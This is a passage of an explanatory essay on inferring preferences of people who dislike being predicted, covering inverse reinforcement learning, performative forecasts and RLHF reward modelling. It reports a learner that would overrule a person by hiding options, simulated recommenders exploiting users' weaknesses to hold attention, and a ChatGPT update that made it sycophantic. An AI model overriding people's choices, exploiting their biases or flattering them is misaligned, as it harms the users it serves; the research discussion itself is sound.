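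Randomness alone isn't enough to please someone who values surprise. *Surprise me!*, an experiment with 118 people, added a "surprise box" to a news service and found that people were more likely to interact when the recommendations were personalised than when they were random. They knew from the box's label to expect a surprise, but not which article they would get, much as Clara knows that a gift is coming.

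Adding recommendations doesn't necessarily make people's choices more surprising to them. In *RecField* (2026), 55 people organised films on a screen, with or without recommendations placed among them. Those who had recommendations rated their favourite films higher on two of the questions, including one about novelty, but not significantly higher on any of the three about unexpectedness. This may be partly because the task led people to work mostly with films they already knew.

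*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a larger test on the shopping platform Dewu. The developers used a language model to guess up to 16 new interests for each user and tried the resulting recommendations on a randomly selected 10% of users. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, while measures of engagement rose by 0.3% or less. Novelty and clicks are only indirect evidence of surprise, since a user may click on something new without being surprised by it.

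In the Dewu test, the rest of the system quickly learned people's interests from their responses to the new products. That is useful if the aim is to find out what they like, but it makes the next recommendation of the same kind less surprising. Macera and te Velde (2016) reach a similar conclusion about gifts from firms to workers in *On the Power of Gifts*. In their theory, gifts have more effect when they are a surprise, the effect fades as workers get used to them, and a firm that has given one should keep giving them forever.

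### Does asking spoil the surprise?

Vanhamme and colleagues call it a paradox that a giver and recipient can't discuss a gift and still keep it a surprise. Both may prefer a surprise but settle for a predictable gift to avoid disappointment.

How much a question spoils the surprise depends on what Clara can infer from it. If the learner asks whether she would like a record this month, it has more or less told her what she is getting. If it asks what would surprise her most and then buys what she names, she will be expecting that too.

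Clara learns much less about her gift if the learner asks about many possible gifts. Suppose it asks her to rate ten, she values each at 5, and it picks one at random. She gives each gift a probability of one tenth, so the one she receives is worth 5 + 3 × 0.9 = 7.7, which is more than the learner could achieve with a novel and a record. If she values only two of the ten at 5 and the rest at nothing, she can infer that she will get one of those two, and the gift is worth 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5.

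The learner can also ask how much she enjoys surprises. If k is the number of points she gains from a gift she had thought impossible (3 in the example), the best chance of a novel for a learner that can commit is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4k}$$

When k is one half or less, the learner should always give a novel. Her answer doesn't spoil the surprise, because it determines only the odds and not the next gift. The learner can tell her the odds, since the calculation assumes that she knows them. But it has to make a new random draw each month. If it turns odds of 7/12 into exactly seven novels a year, she can count them and will know December's gift in advance.

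Explaining a surprise as it happens may do no harm. In the course experiment, students rated recommendations with an explanation 3.39 out of 5 for unexpectedness, and those without one 3.40. But those explanations came with the recommendations, too late to spoil the surprise. A question asked beforehand can hint at a surprise by its timing alone, so a learner checking whether Clara would like a surprise party should ask her well before her birthday.

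## Can behaviour reveal these preferences?

Even if a learner can represent Ana's dislike of being predicted, it still has to work out how strong the dislike is and whether she values defying the loudspeaker or does so against her own interests. Varying the announcements can show how strongly she reacts, but behaviour alone can't show whether the reaction is a value or a bias.

### Value or bias?

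Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's planner from her reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy, so any reward function paired with it fits what the person does.

Such a planner looks contrived, so a learner might hope to rule it out by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Several very simple pairs fit Omar, who always makes the drink that the loudspeaker hasn't named:

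| Planner | Reward function | Omar, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 for defying, 0 for obeying | wants to defy, and does |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 for defying, 0 for obeying | hates defying, but always does it |
| Defies, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | wants nothing |

No pair that fits Omar's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a program that produces the pair can produce the behaviour with one more short step. The pairs in the table are close to this minimum, since a few lines of code can turn a description of his behaviour into any of them. The accounts that people find reasonable are probably longer, because they have to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than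 for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about reasonable accounts as a conjecture, and their proofs assume a programming language in which converting between pairs and behaviour takes little code. They also show that reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

The first row may describe Omar correctly. But a preference for simplicity would favour the same kind of pair for a man who defies the loudspeaker and regrets it every time.

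An appendix to the same paper contains a model that fits Ana closely. It adds a switch to the state that changes the person's behaviour when it is on. Armstrong and Mindermann had manipulation in mind, such as misleading advertisements, but the switch can equally stand for "the loudspeaker has announced coffee". If Ana's defiance is a value, her planner works normally after an announcement, but her reward function lowers the coffee machine's value from 3 to 1, below the kettle's 2. If it is a bias, the machine is still worth 3 to her and the kettle 2, but the announcement disrupts her planner. In both cases she makes tea on 73% of the mornings with an announcement, so observing her further can't show which explanation is correct.

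The difference matters if the learner can overrule her. Suppose it has announced coffee and could now hide the kettle, so that she has to use the machine:

| What the learner does | Average value if defiance is a value | Average value if defiance is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Announces coffee and lets her choose | 1.73 | 2.27 |
| Announces coffee and hides the kettle | 1.00 | 3.00 |

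Hiding the kettle gains 0.73 points if her defiance is a bias and loses the same amount if it is a value. On these numbers, the learner should overrule her whenever it thinks a bias is more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They call this the darker side of an argument against blindly obedient robots, and add that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination.

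Treating defiance as a bias also gives the learner a way to exploit it. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that picked one of 1,000 videos a day for each user. A user's chance of watching to the end depended equally on how well the video matched her preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched her weaknesses. A system that knew both kept users watching about 77% of the time, but they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always picked the video they would most enjoy kept them watching only 46% of the time, but left them better off. Systems that began by knowing only the preferences or only the weaknesses were equally good at holding attention, though the one that knew the weaknesses did more harm at first. These results depend on the systems maximising viewing.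 A learner that maximised coffee sales could exploit Ana's defiance in the same way, by announcing tea.

The learner could ask Ana whether she stands by her defiance, but her answer is also behaviour, so the learner still has to assume something about how it relates to what she wants. People's judgements of their own rationality are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

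Knowing how someone reached a decision would help reveal their preferences. In another of their examples, Alice has a full house at poker and calls. She may want money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided they knew what each step referred to.

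Without access to Ana's reasoning, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about a person's rewards or rationality that can't be learned from observation. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, 2026) makes such an assumption explicit by declaring a level of suboptimality for each person, then keeps only the reward functions consistent with everyone's behaviour and declared level. After an announcement of coffee, Ana's choices fall 0.27 points short of the best possible if her defiance is a value, and 0.73 short if it is a bias. Declaring that she loses at most 0.3 points would rule out the bias, but someone has to choose that limit.

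### Two announcements, two unknowns

Measuring how strongly Ana reacts is easier. In the model used earlier, the chance q that she has coffee after hearing a forecast p is σ(u + c(1 − 2p)), where u is coffee's advantage in silence and c is her dislike of being predicted. Taking log-odds turns this into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = u + c(1-2p)$$

A single forecast gives one equation in two unknowns, u and c. If the loudspeaker always announces the correct 62.4%, u = 0.5 and c = 0 fit her choices as well as u = 1 and c = 2. A learner that retrains until its forecasts come true therefore removes the variation in forecasts that it needs to estimate u and c separately.

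Now suppose the loudspeaker announces 20% on some mornings and 80% on others. She has coffee on 90% of the former and 45% of the latter, which gives log-odds of 2.2 and −0.2:

$$u + 0.6c = 2.2, \qquad u - 0.6c = -0.2$$

Adding the equations gives u = 1, and subtracting them gives c = 2. After 100 mornings with each forecast, the typical error is about 0.2 in u and 0.3 in c, which is small enough to show that she is contrarian. A third forecast would test the model. If she switches abruptly at one half, two forecasts will still produce values for u and c, but she will react to 40% exactly as she does to 20%.

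The learner still can't infer some losses from Ana's choice of drink. If she also loses five points whenever the loudspeaker plays a message, whatever the message and whatever she drinks, her choice doesn't change. The learner could discover this loss by giving her a mute button and seeing what she would give up to use it.

The button could even help the learner tell whether her defiance is a value or a bias. When the loudspeaker always announces coffee, silence is worth 1 point more to her if her defiance is a value, but only 0.46 points more if it is a bias and she foresees its effect. To use this difference, the learner would have to assume that she judges the button more sensibly than the drinks, which may be wrong because she might press the button out of spite.

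### Why ordinary records rarely settle it

A learner usually bases its forecasts on what it knows about the person, and this makes their effect hard to isolate. Suppose it announces an 80% chance of coffee on cold mornings and 20% on warm ones, and Ana's log-odds of having coffee are −0.2 and 2.2. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Dislike of being predicted (c) | Coffee's advantage on cold mornings | Coffee's advantage on warm mornings |
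|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Depending on c, she prefers coffee only in warm weather, equally in all weathers, or only in the cold. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Records of people's characteristics, forecasts and outcomes aren't, in general, enough to determine how the forecasts affected the outcomes if each forecast is a fixed function of the person's characteristics.

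They describe three conditions that can solve the problem. The first is randomness, such as tossing a coin each morning to choose between 20% and 80%, whatever the weather. The second is a forecast that takes only a few values. If the loudspeaker switches from 20% to 80% when the temperature drops below ten degrees, while Ana's taste changes gradually with the weather, a sudden change in her choices at ten degrees must come from the forecast. The third is a forecasting model more complicated than the person's own response to the weather, so that the model's irregularities show up in the person's behaviour. All three require a record of the forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of early warnings about students at risk of dropping out, where an effective warning makes its own prediction less likely to come true.

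If Ana knows that the forecasts are randomised, they are no longer predictions about her, and she may have no reason to defy them. The experiment could then find c = 0 for someone whose c is 2. Hiding the randomisation would mean deceiving her, and neither forecast comes true anyway. If she knows that the learner is studying her, she may also choose in order to influence what it infers, like the people who rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI.

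A more honest design would mix silent mornings with mornings on which the loudspeaker announces the correct 62.4%. Ana could know the whole design, because each announcement would still be a real forecast. The learner could estimate u from her choices on silent mornings, and then c from her choices on the others. But her log-odds differ by only 0.5 between the two kinds of morning, compared with 2.4 before, so estimating c as accurately would take about 14 times as many mornings, or about eight years instead of 200 mornings.

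Someone who cares what the learner privately believes is even harder to study. Her choices can respond only to what she thinks it believes, so changing its belief without telling her has no effect on them. If she hears about the change, the experiment measures her reaction to the news.

Economists have met the same problem in experiments on guilt, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg review. One approach is to ask a giver to guess what the recipient expects. But people may assume that others expect whatever they have already decided to do, which would exaggerate the evidence for guilt. It would also make contrarians harder to detect, since they reveal themselves by doing the opposite of what they think the learner expects. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues instead asked recipients what they expected and showed their answers to the givers. The experimenters didn't tell recipients in advance that givers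 would see their answers, because recipients might then have exaggerated, and the givers knew that recipients hadn't been told. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out, the givers might then wonder what the experimenters were hiding from them.

### Can choices reveal payoffs in a game?

Economists have also argued about whether choices can reveal preferences in games at all. Ken Binmore, a game theorist, defines payoffs by choices, so if a player chooses B when A is available, B has the higher payoff. He wants game theory to make no assumptions about what goes on in people's heads. Lehtinen (2011) objects in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that players never get to choose among all the outcomes.

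In one of his examples, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then chooses between two outcomes. On the left, they are worth 2 and 0 to the first player, and on the right, 3 and 0. She does best by choosing the 2 on the left and the 0 on the right, so he goes left. An observer who concluded from this that he prefers 2 to 3 would be wrong.

Lehtinen takes a more extreme example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. Darcy's choices can't reveal that he would rather she accepted than refused, because she is the one who chooses between those outcomes. Ana is in the same position if she cares about the learner's beliefs. She can choose between coffee and tea, but not between having coffee when the learner expected it and having coffee when it didn't.

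Binmore can reply that we could offer people the outcomes outside the game and describe each one fully enough to include everything they care about. For instance, he treats an umbrella on a wet day and an umbrella on a sunny day as different outcomes. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can represent such hypothetical choices, but argues that only someone who already understands the person's psychology can describe the outcomes correctly.

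Consistent behaviour also does not prove that the description is right. Lehtinen imagines a man who drinks two glasses of milk when visiting some hosts and one glass on a later visit. If the record distinguishes only "milk" from "no milk", his behaviour is perfectly consistent, even though he loathes milk and drinks it to avoid offending anyone. A learner that records only drinks makes the same mistake when it interprets Ana's defiance as a liking for tea.

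Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede a related problem with their own models. If someone's utility depends on another person's beliefs, which she can only guess at, standard methods can't separate her utility from her guess. Suppose a learner silently bets on Ana's drink each morning, and she loses k points if it bets correctly. If she thinks it bets on coffee with probability r, coffee's advantage is u + k(1 − 2r). With u = 1, an advantage of −1 could mean that she is certain it bets on coffee and k = 2, or that she thinks the chance is 75% and k = 4.

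Battigalli and Dufwenberg don't consider it a serious problem that choices alone may not separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. The economist Edi Karni and others have shown that extra assumptions can separate the two in some cases, and researchers can also ask people what they believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also reject the idea that a theory may use only quantities that choices reveal, and they judge their models by whether the predictions hold up in experiments.

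Sometimes choices alone are enough for such a test. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Among honest people, each outcome would make up 16.7% of the reports, while people who wanted only money would all report the best-paid one. 35% reported the best-paid outcome and 25% the second best, as we would expect if some people wanted more money without looking like cheats. When Uri Gneezy and colleagues let an observer also see the actual number, people moved towards either telling the truth or claiming the maximum. The money was the same, so the change is evidence that they cared what the observer would believe. Someone studying a learner could similarly keep the drinks the same and vary what the learner can find out.

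Lehtinen's argument refutes the claim that choices define payoffs, but IRL doesn't depend on that claim. It infers rewards by assuming a planner, and Lehtinen doesn't object to inferring preferences from experiments as long as researchers acknowledge their psychological assumptions.

### People who are still learning

Ana's behaviour may also change because she is still finding out what she likes or how the kitchen works, and these changes can help a learner infer her preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe someone choosing between two buttons, each of which gives her an apple or a banana. If both buttons give each fruit half the time, the choice of an expert who knows this reveals nothing about her taste. A beginner who doesn't know it will press the same button again after getting the fruit she likes and switch after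 getting the other, so her choices reveal which fruit she prefers.

However, the observer has to take into account that she is learning. Giles and Chan simulated people in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations by a beginner, an observer that treated her as an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer that correctly treated her as a beginner usually did much better, even if it was wrong about exactly how she learned.

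Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person, like the no-regret algorithms described earlier, does as well on average in the long run as if she had always taken the best action. They prove that an observer can eventually identify her best action, roughly by assuming that she likes whatever she did last, but can't learn how much she likes anything. For example, if Ana makes coffee every day from the start, she may love coffee and hate tea, or like both equally.

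If her choices instead converge on the noisily rational rule, she still occasionally chooses tea, and does so more often the closer the two drinks are in reward. The observer can therefore estimate the rewards from how often she chooses each drink. If she learns fast enough, the estimate's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of mornings, so observing four times as many mornings roughly halves the error.

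Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the person's current, possibly wrong, beliefs about the rewards. They imagine watching a friend play slot machines without seeing the payouts. If the friend is more likely to play a machine the better she thinks it is, an observer who can estimate those probabilities can infer how much better she thinks one machine is than another.

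The method becomes unstable once she settles on a favourite. In one version of Petriconi and colleagues' model with two machines, suppose her uncertainty about each is one point. If the estimated chance that she plays the first machine rises from 50% to 50.9%, the inferred gap between the machines grows by 0.05 points. If it rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gap grows by 1.5 points. They therefore evaluate their method only on rounds in which she is still exploring.

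All these guarantees assume a reward that doesn't depend on the observer. Giles and Chan, like Abdel Sadek and colleagues, assume that the true reward function is fixed and the observer only watches. Petriconi and colleagues let the friend's beliefs change, but the machines' average payouts stay the same whatever the observer concludes. Suppose the loudspeaker announces coffee every morning, and over a year Ana gradually stops minding the announcements and goes from having coffee on 27% of mornings to 73%. An observer using these methods could conclude that she had gradually discovered how good the coffee was.

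Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees can still cover someone who reacts to announcements, if a coin flip determines each announcement and she keeps reacting to them. Each day's announcement is then part of the state, and each combination of announcement and drink has a fixed reward. But if the loudspeaker announces the observer's latest estimate, tomorrow's announcement depends on everything she has done so far, and their proofs no longer apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by influencing what she does as well as watching her.

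## What does training on human feedback do with these preferences?

Ana's learner studies one person over many mornings. A chatbot's developers usually fit one reward function to ratings from many people, who often rate answers meant for someone else. Only some self-referential preferences survive this process.

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot which coffee beans to buy. It could name and describe some beans, or give the same answer and add, "I know you will love these." Ana would rather not hear that announcement.

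### From ratings to answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. To these comparisons the developers fitted a reward model r, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. They did so by minimising the average of

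$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer that the contractor ranked higher and y_l the one ranked lower. This is the Bradley-Terry model again. Finally, the language model answered new prompts while an algorithm adjusted it to increase

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π(y | x) is the chance that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the same chance before this last stage. The second term penalizes drifting from the earlier model, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

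Training can still preserve Ana's dislike, because the sentence she dislikes is part of y. If contractors tend to rank answers lower when they contain "I know you will love these", the reward model can learn to score such answers lower. She can also write "don't tell me what I'll like" in her prompt, which makes her wish part of x. Ouyang and colleagues found that the trained models followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did, so there is a good chance that the model will follow a wish she states.

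A preference about what the chatbot privately believes cannot affect the reward in this way. Suppose one chatbot has worked out from Ana's earlier questions that she drinks coffee to get through night shifts, and another knows nothing about her. If they give the same answer to the same prompt, they earn the same reward, even if she would hate the first one to know. The reward model also gives the announcement "I know you will love these" the same score whether it is a sales phrase from a chatbot that tells everyone so or a prediction from one that has studied her.

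### Ratings on someone else's behalf

The contractors had not written most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user wanted, and acknowledge that the contractors may have got it wrong. A contractor who reads an announcement such as "I know you will love these" can judge whether it sounds friendly or presumptuous, but nobody has predicted anything about her. The developers also removed personally identifiable information from the training prompts, which protects customers but gives a model less to base a real prediction on. Contractors therefore probably saw few answers that revealed knowledge of a particular person.

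People can be poor judges of what others feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with those that other people and language models attributed to them. Agreement scores ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A contractor guessing how Ana would take an announcement has a similar task, though the study is only an analogy because it was about emotions.

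Some developers now learn from users directly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' own conversations, including their comments on the answers. A user who replies "stop telling me what I like" gives first-hand evidence of that preference.

Direct feedback has its own problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Developers also can't tell from a thumbs-up which sentence the user liked. Ana might approve of an answer because the beans were good, and training would reinforce the announcement as well.

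Ratings of an AI's answers can fail to reflect its influence on people. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personalised arguments changed people's decisions, but the ratings showed no sign of this. A reward model fitted to those ratings would have no basis for penalising such influence.

### When 60% of raters like it

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer with the announcement and 40% prefer the plain one. The reward model doesn't know who gave each rating, so the best it can do is to predict that the announcement wins 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a reward gap of

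$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

The gap is a compromise between raters who want the announcement and raters who don't, so it doesn't describe any individual rater's preference. Similarly, a reward function over drinks had to treat Omar's two reactions as a coin toss.

The final stage of training moves the model towards the policy that maximises the penalised reward, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/λ). If the model used to include the announcement half the time, the small gap of 0.405 changes that probability to σ(0.405/λ). At λ = 1 that is 60%, the same as the share of raters who like it. With stronger optimisation, at λ = 0.1, it is 98%, so nearly everyone hears the announcement even though 40% would rather not.

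The comparisons also leave out how much people care. If those who like the announcement gain 1 point from it and the others lose 3, making it to everyone lowers the average by 0.6 points. If the first group gains 3 points and the second loses 1, making it to everyone raises the average by 1.4, but the ratings are the same as in the first case.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In one of their examples, a company trains an assistant for college applicants. Most users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly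 and badly hurts the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons involve hidden context, no method can always use them to rank answers by average value, even with unlimited data.

They also prove what standard preference learning does instead, when raters compare every pair of answers equally often. It ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average chance of beating the alternatives:

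$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, with p(a, a) = 1/2. This can make the outcome depend on an answer that hardly matters. For example, we could add a third answer about coffee beans that lists ten brands without recommending any. The 60% of raters who like the announcement might rank the plain answer second and the list last, while the other 40% might rank the plain answer first, the list second and the announcement last.

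| Answer | Beats plain | Beats announcement | Beats list | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | – | 40% | 100% | 0.63 |
| With "I know you will love these" | 60% | – | 60% | 0.57 |
| List of ten brands | 0% | 40% | – | 0.30 |

The announcement still beats the plain answer in a direct comparison, but the plain answer now gets the higher reward, by about 0.31 points. So whether the chatbot makes announcements may depend on which other answers the developers happened to include.

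Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the 60% could get their way by claiming to prefer the list to the plain answer. The plain answer's count would fall to 0.43, and the announcement would win. Like the people who rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI, they would be choosing answers to influence what the learner concludes.

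As a partial remedy, they estimate a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on ratings that combined two instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and one to prefer harmless ones, without telling the model which instruction applied. In one version of the method, the text of the answer explained 77% to 89% of the estimated variation in value when the data came from a single instruction, but only 53% when the data were mixed. The drop correctly indicates that the model lacks relevant information. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best version that ranked answers by the low end of their distributions.

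A wide distribution would show developers that people disagree about Ana's announcement, but a cautious chatbot would then drop it for everyone, including the people who enjoy it. The theory also assumes that the hidden context comes from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for raters' incomes. But if the hidden context is how much the chatbot knows about the person, developers change that distribution when they add a memory to a model trained on strangers' ratings.

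### A separate reward for each person

Some methods adapt the reward model to each user instead of pooling everyone's preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) summarises several earlier ones, including VPL, which estimates a hidden variable z for each user from a few comparisons and fits a reward r(s, z), and PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of typical sets of preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, since most will give only a handful of ratings. With any of these methods, Ana could in principle get plain answers while her neighbour gets the announcements he likes.

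Personalized reward models don't yet work reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers of similarly high general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. Human judges scored the answers that met the criteria at least 4.8 out of 5 on them, and the others about 1.5. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. It is a general-purpose model and had no information about the user. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL about 50%, no better than guessing. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, which handicaps methods that need several. Adding a user's history to the input of a standard reward model made the model less accurate, because it hadn't been trained to use one.

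Better accuracy would solve the problem for announcements but not for beliefs. In VPL, the reward depends on z, the learner's estimate of what Ana likes, but the formula uses z only to work out which answers she prefers. It subtracts nothing for the learner having that estimate. The system also has to start profiling Ana before it can discover that she dislikes being profiled.

### People judging assistants that know them

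The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people rated answers based on their own lives. The 87 participants built profiles of themselves from their ChatGPT histories and added recent events. A language model then answered questions they had really asked, once with nine items from the profile and once without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the personal details.

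| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it would meaningfully help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Giving a model more information about people didn't reliably produce answers they preferred, and pushing it to display that information made people less likely to prefer its answers. The effect depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people tended to prefer the personalised answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's impersonal answers by almost two to one.

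Automatic judges chose personalised answers more often than people did. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the personalised answer 45.0% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a standard reward model that could read the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges would therefore train assistants to use personal details more than people want.

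The researchers then fitted a reward R(q, y, M), where q is the question, y the answer and M the remembered information. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences for people it hadn't been trained on, compared with 58.1% for the language-model judge. Answers scored lower when they contained more assumptions about the person than the question justified. This looks like the augmented reward R(s, a, b) from earlier, with M as the learner's belief b. However, both answers in each pair came after the participant had handed over the same M. If a participant disliked that the profile existed, that would lower both answers' scores equally and not affect their choice.

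Ten participants repeated their ratings three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each rating independently matched a stable preference with the same probability, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each rating against an announcement would then multiply the odds that the person dislikes announcements by four. If we initially assume that 60% of people like announcements, three such ratings would raise those odds to about 43 to 1. But this calculation requires pairs of answers that differ only in the announcement. In the study, longer answers and answers with more headings also tended to win, and those two features had the largest weights in the model.

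For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their conversations, and collected ratings of 215 inferences. Most people were curious rather than upset, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising.

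Only some of this discomfort was about errors. Of the 166 inferences that people judged accurate, they thought 23 weren't useful for the system to know, and they were uncomfortable with 15. Those objections resemble a preference about the learner's beliefs. Yet people were much less comfortable with advertisers using an inference (2.58 out of 5) than with the AI company using it (3.75), which suggests that much of their concern was about how the inferences would be used. The researchers also had to show people the inferences to get a reaction, so the ratings combine people's dislike of the system knowing something about them with their dislike of being told about it.

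Smaller interview studies suggest that people want different things from an assistant's memory. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion wanted it to ask before using a memory, while another wanted to be able to correct what it had stored and didn't mention being asked first. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) feared that scattered details could add up to a "comprehensive profile".

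### Teaching people to rate as the model assumes

When ratings don't fit the assumed model, developers can change the model or change how people rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second. Their participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which a van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

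The researchers wanted people to compare routes using one of two rules. Under *partial return*, the usual assumption in RLHF, the better route is the one that earns more points within the clip. Under *regret*, it is the one closer to the best possible play, so a route that leaves the van next to its destination can be better even if it has earned no points yet. Some participants saw each route's score under the rule, some were trained to apply it, and some only saw a differently worded question. For partial return, the question changed from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

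| Intervention | People per group | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, rating in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first figure in each pair is for a control group. All four increases for partial return were statistically significant, as were the first two for regret. In most cases, the reward functions fitted to the new ratings also led to better driving more often. But the groups were small, and routes through a grid are very different from a chatbot's answers.

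In the game, these methods probably changed only how people expressed their preferences, since the researchers had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. But people could follow a rule without agreeing with it. After the training, the researchers asked them how often they had agreed with their rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The group trained on regret averaged 6.3 and the group trained on partial return only 4.2, although both followed their rule about 75% of the time.

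Nobody has given Ana her preferences in advance. If a developer trained raters to compare only the quality of the recommended beans, their ratings would no longer reflect their feelings about the announcement. The reward model would predict the ratings more accurately but be worse at representing what the raters wanted. Someone who resents a machine for defining her values might also resent being taught how to state them.

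Raters may not notice when the record of their choices is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected.

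That heading is a false statement about a person's preference. Participants objected to 9% of the swaps, and we would expect more objections if most people defied such statements by reflex. But the answers were unfamiliar text that mattered little to the participants, and objecting took more effort than going along. Some people also noticed without objecting, since nine participants who reported none of their swaps described the manipulation afterwards.

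Wrong labels like these are hard to detect later. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a standard dataset, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Depending on the model, reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average reward gap between better and worse answers. Reversals did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on close calls. A mild dislike of announcements would often produce close calls, so careless or mistaken ratings could easily erase it.

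### Objecting to the whole procedure

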